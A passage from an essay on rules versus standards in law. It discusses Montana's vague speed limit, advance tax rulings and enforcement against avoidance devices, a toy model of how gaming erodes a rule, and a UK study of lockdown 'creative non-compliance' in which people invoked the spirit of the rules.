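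From 1995, Montana used a very open standard that required daytime drivers only to keep to a "reasonable and prudent" speed. A driver ticketed for driving 85 miles an hour challenged the law, and in 1998 the state's supreme court struck it down as too vague. Micro-directives would have met that objection by telling each driver the limit in advance.

In tax, *When the IRS Prefers Not to* accepts that clear lines almost always invite new forms of planning, but still favors them over leaving the application open. It argues that uncertainty is unfair to honest planners, while the authorities often fail to act against the worst abuses. Automatic enforcement would fix the failure to act, but it would not help honest planners unless they could also find out how the rule applies to their plans before committing to them.

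An enforcer could give binding answers in advance, though advisers would use them to search for the limit of what is allowed. It could also apply each new reading only to future conduct. The family could then keep what it had earned from the tower but would have to reduce its output from now on. However, this lets people use every new device without penalty until the enforcer rules against it. If a device saves £10 million a year and the ruling takes three years, its users keep £30 million.

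That drawback may be acceptable, because leaving the application open stops devices from accumulating. In the toy model of decline, nobody who started gaming ever stopped, so the rule's effect fell towards 40%. Suppose instead that rulings end half of all gaming each year and the people affected have to look for a new device, with the model's other numbers unchanged. Gaming then levels off at a sixth of the people able to do it, and the rule keeps about 90% of its effect. If a timid or slow enforcer ends only a tenth of gaming each year, the rule keeps 70%.

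### The spirit of lockdown

The people bound by a law, as well as its enforcers, can appeal to its purpose. Meers, Halliday and Tomlinson (2021), in *Creative Non-compliance*, interviewed people in the UK and held online focus groups between April and August 2020, during the first COVID-19 lockdown. Some participants admitted breaking the restrictions but said they had kept to the spirit of the rules. They worked out what a rule was for and judged their own behaviour acceptable in light of that aim.

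This reverses creative compliance, in which people keep to the letter of a law but defeat its purpose. Meers and colleagues don't think these participants were cynical about the rules, because they supported the aim of stopping the virus. The government had also encouraged them to think this way. Prime Minister Boris Johnson appealed to "good British common sense" while his government issued long, detailed regulations.

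The study can't show how common such reasoning was, or how often people decided what they wanted to do and found the justification later. But it suggests that if a law consisted only of its purpose, everybody would have to interpret it before acting, and people might tend to do so in their own favour. Even sincere people could get it wrong, because they could see only their own case. If a careful visit to a friend has a one-in-10,000 chance of spreading the virus, each visitor can reasonably think their own visit harmless, but a million such visits would cause about 100 infections.

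A strict ban on visits avoids this, but it also forbids some visits its writers would have wanted to allow, such as one to a friend in despair. An enforcer that judged by purpose could permit those visits and refuse most of the others. But it would have to rely on what people told it about their friends, and people would soon learn which descriptions got a visit approved.
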